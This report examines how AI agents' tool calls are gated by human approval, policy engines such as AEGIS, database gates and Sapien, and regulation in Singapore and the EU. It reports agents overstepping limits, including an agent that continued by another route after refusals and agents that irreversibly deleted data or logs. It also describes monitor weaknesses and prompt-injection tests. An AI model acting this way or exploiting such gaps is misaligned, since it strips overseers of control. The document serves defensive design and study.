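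But fewer requests may not help by themselves. In one version of Yan's experiment, a model filtered the actions first, so participants answered 10 prompts instead of 18. All 7 unrequested actions were among the 10. Participants stopped 53.9% of them, no better than the 59.6% in the group that answered everything. (Both numbers of prompts are small, so this doesn't show that cutting 200 prompts to 10 would be useless.)

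In another version, participants first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This also cut the number of prompts to about 11, but these participants stopped about 20 percentage points fewer unrequested actions than people who approved everything one by one. Most had set their rules to "ask" and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel protected. Yan recruited extra people for this group after the initial random assignment, which weakens the comparison a little.

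The content of the request seems to matter more. Hossain and colleagues compared four prompts, with 20 volunteers for each. People approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests when they saw only a short description of the action. Showing the exact arguments lowered this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps lowered it to 32.5%. The last prompt combined the same facts from the log into one statement of the consequence, and people approved 24.2%. In one example, the statement was that an attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the approved auditor. It didn't call this a violation, so reviewers still had to compare it with the user's instruction to send only summary totals.

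Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two prompts could be due to chance, and the study was exploratory. Claude Code already shows the command, so 43.3% is a fairer baseline for it than 55.0%. Approvals of harmless requests also fell, from 91.7% with the shortest prompt to 85.8% with the last.

A full explanation also takes longer to read. The median decision took 33 seconds with the consequence statement and 16 with the short description. At 33 seconds each, five requests would take less than three minutes, but 50 would take nearly half an hour, which few users would tolerate. Full explanations are therefore practical only if the runtime has already removed most of the requests.

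The most useful fact about a potentially irreversible action is often whether anyone can undo it, but prompts usually show a command instead. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* counts 31 incident reports in which the prompt didn't tell the user enough. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it also approves everything in the script. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether an action can be rolled back and how. For the cloud volume, the runtime could look up the retention rules in the provider's records and display "Deletes 400 GB of production data. No snapshot. Not recoverable."

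Timing matters too. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming everything at the end, when an early mistake may already have spread. However, people may prefer an arrangement that doesn't make them more accurate. Wang and colleagues propose asking some questions even earlier, during planning. For example, the agent could ask which environments the clean-up covers before it starts, while the user is already thinking about the task.

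However, approving a plan can't replace approving the deletion, just as approving an engineer's production access can't. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. But a plan to "remove unused volumes" doesn't identify which volumes the agent will later decide are unused, so the runtime needs to stop at the deletion call. Li and colleagues found that warnings work best when they interrupt the task and are easy to verify, so the prompt for that call should look different from routine prompts and put the evidence one click away.

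Finally, reviewers need a way to refuse a whole approach as well as a single action. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from Codex, which then continued another way without requesting approval. The developer couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest separate answers for "not this action" and "not this approach". The runtime can enforce the first by blocking identical calls. Enforcing the second requires judging whether a different call takes the same approach, so it would usually need a classifier, which would miss some cases.

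## AEGIS, deterministic gates and Sapien: tests of policies enforced before tool calls

Ordinary code can make some approval decisions without a person or a classifier, for example by checking whether a refund exceeds $500 or whether a customer's ticket allows cancellation. Three systems from 2026 test the limits of such rules. AEGIS scans the text of each call, a set of small checks called gates reads the database before each change, and Sapien has a model write a new policy for every task. They differ most in who writes the rules and which facts the rules can use.

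### Trigger, condition and consequence

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger (the event that activates it), a check (a set of conditions that must all hold) and an enforcement (what happens if they do). In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The trigger is a transfer, the check is that the recipient isn't a verified family member, and the enforcement is to ask the user. The money goes out if Bob is the user's son, but the user gets a question first if the agent has picked a new colleague called Bob.

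This works only if the code that checks the condition is correct. If the code compares names, it will accept either Bob as the son, so it should compare account numbers instead.

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, write the general form as a function:

$$D(\text{tool}, \text{arguments}, \text{state}, \text{policy}) \in \{\text{ALLOW}, \text{PROMPT}, \text{DENY}\}$$

The state is the runtime's current state, and PROMPT means holding the call for approval. Each rule in the policy has one condition on the tool's name, one on the arguments and one on the state, plus an outcome that applies when all three hold. (In Microsoft's specification, a manifest attaches such rules to particular checkpoints.)

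Agentao's runtime first refuses anything on a fixed list of unsafe actions. It then checks the restrictions for the current run, the host application's rules and the defaults for the current mode, in that order, and the first match decides. If nothing matches, a tool whose developer marked it as needing confirmation gets PROMPT, and any other tool gets ALLOW. A known tool that no rule covers therefore runs without review if its developer forgot to mark it. Jin and colleagues call the procedure conservative, and it refuses malformed calls and unknown tools, but a company whose tools can take irreversible actions should change the final default from ALLOW to DENY.

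In one of the paper's examples, a support agent may send a reply to a customer only if the call's "confidence" argument is at least 0.9. The model fills in that argument, so the rule relies on the model's own report of its confidence. Checking the ticket's category in the support system would be safer. The paper has no measurements, so it is useful here mainly because it clearly states what a verdict can depend on.

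### A refund rule that needs history

Suppose a company forbids refunds above $500 unless the agent has checked the customer's identity earlier in the session. In AgentSpec's form, the rule might be:

```
rule @large_refund
trigger RefundInvoice
check amount_over_500
      !invoice_owner_verified
enforce stop
end
```

The agent now proposes refunding $4,800 on an invoice that belongs to a customer named Ana. The right verdict depends on what happened before:

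| Earlier in the session | Verdict | What the runtime must know |
|---|---|---|
| No identity check | Deny | That no check took place |
| Ana passed an identity check | Allow | The result, and whose identity it was |
| Ana failed an identity check | Deny | The result, since the call alone looks the same as a pass |
| Ben passed an identity check | Deny | That the invoice belongs to Ana |

The proposed call is identical in all four rows, so a policy that checks only the tool and its arguments must either block the legitimate refund or allow the three bad ones.

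The runtime can do better with only a little memory. It can keep a set of verified customers, which starts empty, and add a customer when an identity check succeeds. When the agent proposes a large refund, the runtime looks up the invoice's owner in the billing system and allows the call only if the owner is in the set.

Agentao's rule form can't quite express this because it tests the arguments and the state separately. A rule can require that somebody passed an identity check, but it can't connect that person to the invoice in the call. It would deny the refund in the first and third rows and wrongly allow it in the fourth. The remedy is to let one condition read both together, as the general function $D$ can.

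The rule also checks each refund separately, so ten refunds of $480 add up to $4,800 without triggering it. The company should apply the limit to each customer's running total, and store that total with the customer's account so that a new session doesn't reset it. Agentao's published loop decides whether to allow every call in a batch before it runs any of them, so the runtime has to add each allowed refund to the total before it checks the next call.

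### AEGIS: scanning the text of a call

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) presents a checkpoint that developers can add to an existing Python agent with two lines of code. The checkpoint modifies the software libraries the agent uses to communicate with its model. When the model's response contains a tool call, the modified library suspends the call and sends it to a separate gateway. AEGIS works with 14 agent frameworks in Python, JavaScript and Go.

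The gateway first extracts all the text in a tool call's arguments, up to 32 levels deep. If there is too much to extract, it treats the call as suspicious. It then compares the text with 22 patterns in seven categories, such as database commands hidden inside a query or paths to password files. Finally, it applies the company's policies, which are written as JSON Schemas, a standard format for describing valid data.

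The gateway blocks any call that violates a policy. If a call violates no policy but the risk is high, the gateway holds it for a person to review, and the agent can't run tools or call its model in the meantime. The reviewer has five minutes to respond, but the paper doesn't specify what happens if nobody does.

Yuan and colleagues tested AEGIS on 48 attacks, and it blocked all of them. It also wrongly blocked 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). AEGIS added a median delay of about 8 milliseconds, which is negligible next to the seconds a model takes to respond.

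The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers chose the attacks from known techniques, in much the same categories as the patterns they had written. Even if the 48 attacks were a random sample of real ones, a true miss rate of up to about 6% would fit the result. The paper also has no real baseline. Its chart compares AEGIS with AgentDojo and ToolEmu, which are environments for testing agents, not defenses, so we can't tell whether AEGIS does better than a short list of forbidden words.

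The false-block rate depends on the workload. All six wrongly blocked calls were legitimate database queries that used "or" in their conditions, which resembles a common attack. An agent that mainly writes such queries would have far more than 1.2% of its calls wrongly blocked. The researchers suggest exceptions for particular tools.

A more basic limit is that AEGIS looks for suspicious text, and many harmful actions contain none. A call that refunds $4,800 to the wrong customer contains only an invoice number and an amount. A JSON Schema could block any refund above $500, but it checks one call's arguments at a time and can't express the identity rule. Text matching is also a poor way to keep a database read-only. The paper's sample policy blocks queries containing words such as "CREATE", so it would stop a harmless read of a column named "CREATED_AT". It can also miss writes that its list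 doesn't cover. A database account with read-only access solves both problems.

AEGIS also keeps a log in which each record includes a digest of the previous one, so an auditor can detect later edits. It checks and logs only calls that go through the modified libraries, so it misses requests that a script sends directly to the database.

### Gates that read the database

A checkpoint usually makes an agent safer but somewhat less useful. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) asked whether it could instead help an agent complete more tasks. They used the airline part of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written policy. The airline's tools don't enforce that policy, so they let the agent cancel a reservation even when the policy forbids it. In 78% of the observed failures, the database ended up wrong but no tool reported an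 error.

Their remedy is a set of gates, each a short piece of code that reads the proposed call and the current database, then allows or rejects the call. A rejection goes back to the agent with a reason. The gates use no model and can't change any data.

The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, an older small model. Over 50 tasks with five attempts each, it succeeded in 29.6% of attempts without the gates and 42.0% with them. A repeat with 15 new attempts per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent with the gates, as the share of tasks it completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%.

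Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate rejected something. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be due to chance. This is good evidence that the gates caused the improvement.

The individual gates varied enormously. Reddy and colleagues counted a block as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoided that change:

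| Gate | What it rejects | Blocks | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancelling a reservation that isn't eligible | 161 | 161 |
| Read first | Changing a record the agent hasn't read in this session | 90 | 70 |
| Baggage | Removing bags or charging the wrong price for them | 42 | 2 |
| Passengers | Changing the number of passengers | 9 | 9 |

The baggage gate always returned the same answer for the same input, but it was wrong 40 times out of 42. A company should therefore test each rule against real work before enforcing it.

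When the researchers removed gates one at a time from a slightly larger set, task success fell only when they removed the cancellation gate. It rose when they removed the passenger gate, even though all nine of that gate's blocks were correct. The increase may be noise, but task success is the wrong reason to keep or drop a safety check, because a correct block can leave the agent with no way to finish. In one task, the same gate kept blocking the agent, which failed all five attempts.

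The cancellation gate did best in a task where the customer lies to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the gates handled the task correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without them did so at most once in 16. The gate takes the facts from the reservation record, so the customer's story can't affect its decision.

Gates didn't help in two comparisons. In the benchmark's retail section, where the tools already refuse forbidden changes, adding gates lowered the number of successful attempts from 40 to 37 out of 64, largely because a bug blocked corrected requests that the tool would have accepted. In a separate test of function calling, the gate rejected nothing in 200 cases. If a company controls the tool, the best place for the rule is usually inside it.

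The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from blocking calls and how much from the explanation that follows. Results in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) suggest that the explanation may have contributed. IBM's CUGA agent completed 46.2% of a set of business tasks without policies and 78.2% with five policies. Shlomov and colleagues attribute the gain to step-by-step guidance, warnings about unreliable tools and a rule for declining unsupported questions, none of which involves holding a call for approval. Reddy and colleagues also didn't test a stronger prompt, and they wrote the gates for the same 50 tasks they measured.

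A newer model, GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6% with the same gates, but the test made only five attempts per task, so the true gain could be close to zero. The clearer finding is that in 43 of 250 attempts, GPT-5.2 still proposed changes that the gates rejected.

The gates fail open, so if one crashes, the system records the error and lets the call run. This would be a poor choice for irreversible actions, because a bug can switch off the protection against a forbidden cancellation.

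### Sapien: a new policy for every task

A company can write gates for an airline's agent because it knows what the agent should do. Gates are harder to write for a general assistant, since sending money is right for one request and theft for another. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a model write a policy for each task before the agent starts. The model reads only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so instructions planted in an email can't influence the initial policy.

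A Sapien policy describes the permitted sequences of calls. If the user asks to refund whoever sent money last week, the policy can require the agent to list recent transactions, store the result, and then send money only to senders and in amounts that appear in that list. A policy can also allow steps to repeat or run in any order. When code can't check a condition, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document, the policy can call a model to answer a narrow yes-or-no question.

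Sapien turns the policy into a state machine and tracks every state the run could be in. If two subtasks both begin with an inbox search, for example, a search could belong to either, so Sapien keeps both states until a later call rules one out. It denies a call if none of the remaining states permits it.

Sapien can't write a complete policy for some requests at the start. If the user says "do the tasks on my to-do list", Sapien first permits only reading the list, then writes the rest of the policy from its contents. This is reasonable because the user has delegated the instructions to the list, but anyone who can edit the list can add tasks of their own.

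The tests compared Sapien against two baselines: no policy, and a simpler policy that lists the tools allowed for each task. The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.8 Flash on two benchmarks. AgentDojo has 97 short tasks, and Toolathlon has 108 longer ones across 32 applications. To measure security, the researchers assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent, and counted an attack as blocked only if the policy permitted no sequence of tool calls that would achieve the attacker's goal.

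| Test | Attacks per model | Blocked by a list of tools | Blocked by Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 949 | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 212 | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 20 tasks, four models | 40 | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

These results measure how much protection remains if the model itself resists none of the attacks, which is what matters for an irreversible action. They don't estimate how often attacks would succeed in practice, since models resist many of them without help. One difference between the benchmarks is that Toolathlon's attacks use tools the task itself needs, so a list of allowed tools has to include them. Only a rule about arguments and history can distinguish an attack from legitimate use of the same tool.

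Tiffany and colleagues found that over 80% of the attacks Sapien missed depended on meaning, such as false content in a file the agent was supposed to write. Others got through because the policy was too loose, for instance when it specified a new file's folder but not its name. The researchers disabled a tool that runs arbitrary Python code and required extra conditions on terminal commands, so the results don't carry over to an agent that can run any program.

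Agents completed nearly as many tasks with Sapien as with no policy. On AgentDojo, they finished one to five fewer of the 97 tasks, and on the full Toolathlon set their success rate was within four percentage points of the no-policy rate. Some tasks failed because the model that wrote the policies guessed at data it had not been shown. For example, one policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel", but the database contained "London Luxury".

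The increase in time was larger. Toolathlon tasks took an average of 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without a policy, mostly because writing the policy took about two and a half minutes. On AgentDojo's short tasks, writing the policy took about two-thirds of the total time.

Sapien returns each denial to the agent with the condition that failed, and never asks the user. On Toolathlon, the agent resolved 84% of denials within one retry. On AgentDojo, only 17 of 54 denials were followed by an allowed call, because the policy had usually blocked the main action, such as sending the email, and the agent had no other way to complete the task.

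People approve many dangerous requests, so it seems sensible to make routine denials without asking them. But approval is still needed. If the user asks the agent to delete the wrong file, Sapien allows the deletion because it fits the request. Tiffany and colleagues suggest adding a separate confirmation step after Sapien for high-stakes actions. The reviewer at that step would see only calls that already fit the task, so the requests should be fewer and better.

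### Who writes the rule and where the facts come from

The identity rule for large refunds shows what each system depends on:

| | AEGIS | Gates | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | Developers, with optional help from a model | Developers | A model, for each task |
| Facts available to a rule | One call's arguments | Arguments, the database and what the agent has read | The task's earlier calls and results |
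| Identity rule | A schema can't express it | Possible, if the runtime records identity checks | Possible, but the model must learn of the rule |

The last entry matters most for a company. Sapien writes its policy from the user's request, and a customer who asks for a $4,800 refund won't mention the company's identity rule. Unless that rule is in the tool's documentation, the policy will probably leave it out. Because Sapien only limits the agent to what the user asked for, an agent that handles refunds also needs gates to enforce what the company permits.

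Sapien also assumes that tool documentation is written in good faith. Outside companies write much of the documentation for tools that agents reach through MCP, so a malicious description could influence the policy itself. This is a reason to review descriptions and pin their versions.

Gates base their verdicts on database records. This works well when a customer lies to the agent, but a wrong record will produce a wrong verdict every time.

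In *ActGov*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise on who writes the rules. A model drafts them, a mathematical solver searches for any case where they would break a stated safety requirement, and an administrator confirms them before use. This catches contradictions and gaps that a tired reviewer might miss. However, the proof covers a simplified description of each call, and a model fills in part of that description at runtime, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. If the model gets that wrong, a rule can still give the wrong verdict even though it passed the solver's check.

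### Steps that no check can force

Even a perfect policy engine cannot enforce every policy. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) worked out which policies a mechanism can enforce on programs in general if it only watches them run. As Basin (2012) summarises the result, the policy must be a safety property, roughly a requirement that something bad never happens.

More precisely, write a run as a sequence of actions $\sigma$ and let $P$ be the set of runs that comply. The policy is a safety property if

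$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \;\; \forall \tau : \;\; \sigma_{1..i}\,\tau \notin P.$$

This means that every run that breaks the policy has a first point after which no continuation $\tau$ could repair it. A monitor can stop the run just before that point. Rules about a run's history can meet this condition. For example, a large refund without an identity check breaks the identity rule at once, whatever the agent does later.

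The company might also require the agent to notify the customer after each refund. An agent that has issued a refund but not sent the notice hasn't broken this rule, because it could still send the notice later. This remains true however many other actions it takes first, so the monitor never reaches a point where it should report a violation. A deadline would create such a point, but stopping the agent when the deadline passes still doesn't send the notice.

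Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in Sapien. If a planted instruction persuades the agent to give up, Sapien does nothing because the agent makes no forbidden call.

*PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested an agent on τ²-bench's telecom tasks, which require it to lead a customer through troubleshooting steps in the right order. The agent completed 19% of the tasks in all four attempts with no guard, and 20% with a guard that checked each proposed change against the whole conversation. This rose to 61% when a second model tracked the procedure and told the agent which step came next. On the airline tasks, where few rules concern order, the guard that checked each change produced most of the improvement on its own.

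PolicyGuide only advises the agent, however. It removes the first unauthorised change after each customer message, but the agent can get the change through by immediately repeating it.

*Think Before You Act* (2026) treats giving up as an action that needs a check. Before the agent ends its attempt, a separate model looks for required troubleshooting steps the agent hasn't done and sends it a list of them. The agent gets only one reminder and can then give up anyway. With the full system, the share of telecom tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 solved in all three runs rose from 39.5% to 80.7%. The system also lets a proposed change run unchecked after two rejected attempts, which would be a bad rule for deletions.

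A company that needs a later step to happen has two better options. It can have ordinary software perform the step, such as sending the notice when the payment service confirms the refund. AgentSpec allows something similar because its rules can run actions of their own. Or the company can require the step to happen before the agent's action. For example, a monitor can easily refuse a risky change until a backup exists, but no monitor can guarantee that an agent will take a backup after starting the change.

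### Missing rules, hidden effects and stale facts

The simplest way a policy check fails in practice is that nobody wrote the rule it needed. Having a model write the rules doesn't remove this problem. When OpenAI's o1 wrote AgentSpec rules for robot tasks, about 96% of the actions the rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71% of the hazards. Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults are the best protection, because a runtime that blocks every irreversible call that isn't explicitly permitted doesn't depend on someone foreseeing each hazard.

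A check can also miss an effect that the tool call's arguments don't reveal, as when a tool runs a script. Tiffany and colleagues recommend giving agents narrow tools for this reason. If a tool only sends money, the recipient and amount describe nearly everything that matters about the call. A company could replace a general database tool with one that refunds an invoice and another that updates an address, and write a precise rule for each.

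Finally, the facts may change between the check and the action, as they did for the refund that a manager approved after six hours. Reddy and colleagues' gates read the database just before each change, but at a real airline a passenger could still check in at the airport in between. The database can detect such changes by giving each record a version number that increases with every change. The gate might approve a cancellation for version 12, and the database then cancels the reservation only if the record is still at that version. Otherwise the database rejects the cancellation, and the gate has to check again.

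## Singapore's agentic AI framework and the EU AI Act: which approvals official texts require

Official texts mostly let companies decide which of their agents' actions need a person's approval. Singapore's framework for AI agents recommends human approval of irreversible actions, but it is voluntary. The EU AI Act is binding, but for certain systems it requires only that people be able to oversee them, not that they approve each action. Six cybersecurity agencies advise companies to use agents only for low-risk tasks.

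### Singapore's checkpoints for human approval

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency, published its framework in January 2026 and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations to "define significant checkpoints or action boundaries that require human approval", especially before sensitive actions. It suggests four kinds:

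| Kind of action | IMDA's examples | What the organisation still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | Editing sensitive data, final decisions in healthcare or law, actions that may create liability | Which data and decisions count |
| Irreversible | Permanently deleting data, sending communications, making payments | Whether small payments count |
| Atypical | Opening a database outside the agent's work, choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median | What is normal for this agent |
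| User-defined | Purchases above an amount the user sets | Which limits users may set |

IMDA uses "irreversible" more loosely than Waghmare and Sufi do, since it includes payments, which a company can often get back. Elsewhere in the framework, IMDA describes an arrangement in which only payments above a set amount need approval. An organisation could set that amount at $50 or $50,000 and still follow the framework.

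IMDA is firmer about how to enforce the limits. It prefers controls in the system to instructions in a prompt, which an agent may bypass or "forget". It recommends denying an action by default if the reviewer can't be reached, or if the agent attempts a new action that no approval policy covers. As a rule of thumb, people shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. A support employee who may not issue refunds therefore couldn't use the agent to issue one.

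Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests that reviewers write down their reasons before they approve or reject. It also suggests showing a confidence score, though a score the agent gives itself would be weak evidence.

### Reviewers who approve by habit

IMDA warns that reviewers may suffer from alert fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially after it has worked well for a while. It recommends training reviewers, making sure they know the subject, and regularly auditing their decisions. The May version added two measures for these audits, the override rate (the share of actions that reviewers reject or change) and the time reviewers take to respond. A low override rate or a short response time may indicate rubber-stamping.

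Neither override rates nor response times show whether a reviewer catches mistakes. When nearly all requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer overrides almost as few as someone who approves everything. Response times help somewhat, but a reviewer can look at a request for 30 seconds without understanding it. Test requests like those in Anthropic's experiment would distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones much better.

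Some of IMDA's case studies set a lower standard than its advice. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, asks for approval before it runs shell commands, but the approval then becomes permanent for that project or command, much like clicking "always allow". CodeBuddy can still ask again if a later command looks suspicious.

Dayos, which automates business software, sorts its IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval for another 30%, and is barred from the remaining 10%, such as changes to production systems. This is a sensible way to save reviewers' attention. However, Dayos puts access requests in the first group because it considers them fully reversible, and withdrawing someone's access to a confidential file doesn't undo their having read it. Letting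 the agent handle routine access requests may be acceptable, as long as it can't grant access to anything sensitive.

The framework does not legally require any of this. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the ministry's launch notice, describes the framework as guidance that recommends measures, and the law firm CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* calls it a best-practice guide. IMDA's wording is mostly "should" and "should consider". A contract or a sector's regulator could still require human approval at a particular company.

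### Article 14: the ability to intervene

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is binding, but it covers only high-risk systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and creditworthiness assessment, and systems that are part of products covered by laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must supply it in a form that enables the people assigned to oversee it to:

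- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build the measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out.

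Nothing on the list requires a person to approve an action before it happens. The article's last paragraph does require such approval, but only for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

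However, the general duty could still be interpreted as requiring a checkpoint for some irreversible actions, because a person can override such an action only before it takes effect. A stop button wouldn't have helped at PocketOS, where the whole deletion took nine seconds. A regulator could reasonably conclude that people can't oversee such an agent effectively unless the runtime holds such actions for approval. A provider could answer that oversight only has to be proportionate, and that narrow permissions or a recovery period reduces the risk enough. A regulator might accept either measure, depending on the harm at stake.

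The provider must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but the article sets no minimum share of errors they must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that overseers have a stop button and have attended a course on automation bias, but only an experiment would show whether they notice a wrong decision.

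### When Article 14 applies

Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product laws in Annex I.

Both dates still stood on 20 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready, so Legal 500 advises companies not to plan for another extension.

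If a company puts a high-risk system into service before the relevant date, the Act's requirements apply only if the company significantly changes the design afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For agents, whether the requirements apply could depend on whether replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant design change, which is a matter of interpretation. A company may replace the model several times a year while keeping the same tools and permissions, and each replacement can change which actions the agent proposes.

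The Omnibus also provides for Commission guidelines on how to apply Articles 8 to 15, including Article 14. The guidelines could settle whether some irreversible actions need approval in advance.

### Advice from six cybersecurity agencies

On 1 May 2026, six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released joint guidance on agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (CISA, 2026). It advises organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access (ASD's ACSC, 2026).

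In one of its examples, a company gives an agent wide access so it can install security patches. An employee asks the agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent irreversibly deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, even though the employee isn't in the IT group that should control them. The runtime could have prevented this by checking the employee's authority as well as the agent's.

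In another example, a customer-support agent checks permissions at start-up and then reuses the result. An attacker takes over a connected scheduling component and gets the agent to use account-management functions that should have required verification for each request. Saltzer and Schroeder saw this danger in reusing earlier checks. But software could do the verification, so this example doesn't establish a need for human approval.

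Doolpa's *CISA, NSA and Five Eyes Allies Release First Joint Agentic AI Security*, a secondary summary of the joint guidance, lists human approval for irreversible operations, such as financial transactions, data deletion and infrastructure changes, among the recommendations. The guidance is advice and doesn't create a legal duty.

### A bank's agent that closes accounts

Suppose a bank gives its customer-service agent a tool that closes accounts. A customer complains about a monthly fee, and the agent proposes closing her account. The bank might be able to reopen it the next day, but by then her salary payment may have bounced and her rent may be late. The three texts lead to different answers:

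| | Singapore's framework | EU AI Act, Article 14 | Six agencies' guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Voluntary | Binding from 2 December 2027, if the agent falls under Annex III | Advice |
| Must a person approve each closure? | Recommended if the bank treats closure as high-stakes or irreversible | Not expressly; a regulator might infer it (interpretation) | Recommended for irreversible operations, according to Doolpa |
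| What the bank decides | Which closures need approval, who reviews them and how quickly | How to make oversight effective, within the provider's instructions | Whether closing accounts is low-risk enough for an agent |
| Can a model be the only reviewer? | No, if the bank follows the advice on human approval | Perhaps for single closures, but people must oversee the system (interpretation) | It could verify authority, but that isn't human approval (interpretation) |

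Under the EU AI Act, the bank first has to work out whether the agent is high-risk. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes one field in Annex III as "access to essential services". The financial uses that Legal 500 lists are assessing creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance. These don't include access to a bank account, though Cuatrecasas' broader description might seem to. On this interpretation, an agent that only carries out customers' requests to close their accounts is probably not high-risk, but one that chooses accounts to close by assessing how likely customers are to repay their debts could well be.

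Adding an employee who approves every closure may not change the classification. According to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), the Commission's draft guidance on employment systems focuses on a system's actual influence on decisions, so a system can be high-risk even if a person formally makes the final decision. By analogy, if the bank's employee nearly always accepts the agent's choice, the agent still has most of the influence.

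If the agent isn't high-risk, Article 14 doesn't apply to it. The bank would still have to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI system, a duty that has applied since 2 August 2026. Banking and consumer laws may also restrict closures.

If the agent is high-risk, the bank must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* traces this duty to Article 26(2). Using the stop button after the agent has blocked a customer's card but before it has paid out her balance would leave her without access to her money, which is not a safe state. The runtime should either finish closing the account or undo the steps already taken.

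The bank could avoid much of the difficulty by letting the agent prepare closures but not carry them out. In another of IMDA's case studies, Bank of Singapore uses agents this way to draft reports on where customers' wealth comes from. Its agents can't make decisions, and people check the figures in the documents and approve the final report. For the account-closing agent, an employee would review the draft and close the account in the bank's own system, which the agent can't access.

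### Whether a model can count as human oversight

Codex's Auto-review and Claude Code's classifier both let a model decide whether an action may go ahead. IMDA welcomes agents that monitor other agents, but as a complement to human oversight. If the bank followed its advice, a classifier could screen out bad closures before a person reviewed the rest. It could also decide alone about actions that need no human approval, but it couldn't approve an irreversible closure.

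Article 14 assigns oversight to "natural persons", meaning human beings, so a model can't fill that role. But the article doesn't require approval of each action, so a model could arguably review individual account closures while trained employees monitor the whole system, examine samples and stop it when something goes wrong. This interpretation is stronger if the employees can still reverse the model's decisions. The bank could suspend an account for 30 days before closing it permanently, while still accepting incoming payments. An employee who found a mistaken closure on the tenth day could restore the account before the customer lost anything.

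This preference for human approvers is in some tension with the evidence, since Anthropic's classifier caught far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. But catching errors is only one purpose of an approval. IMDA also wants a person to be accountable for what an agent does, and a classifier can't be accountable to a customer who loses her account. The bank has good reason to use both, with the classifier refusing obvious mistakes and a named employee deciding the remaining closures.
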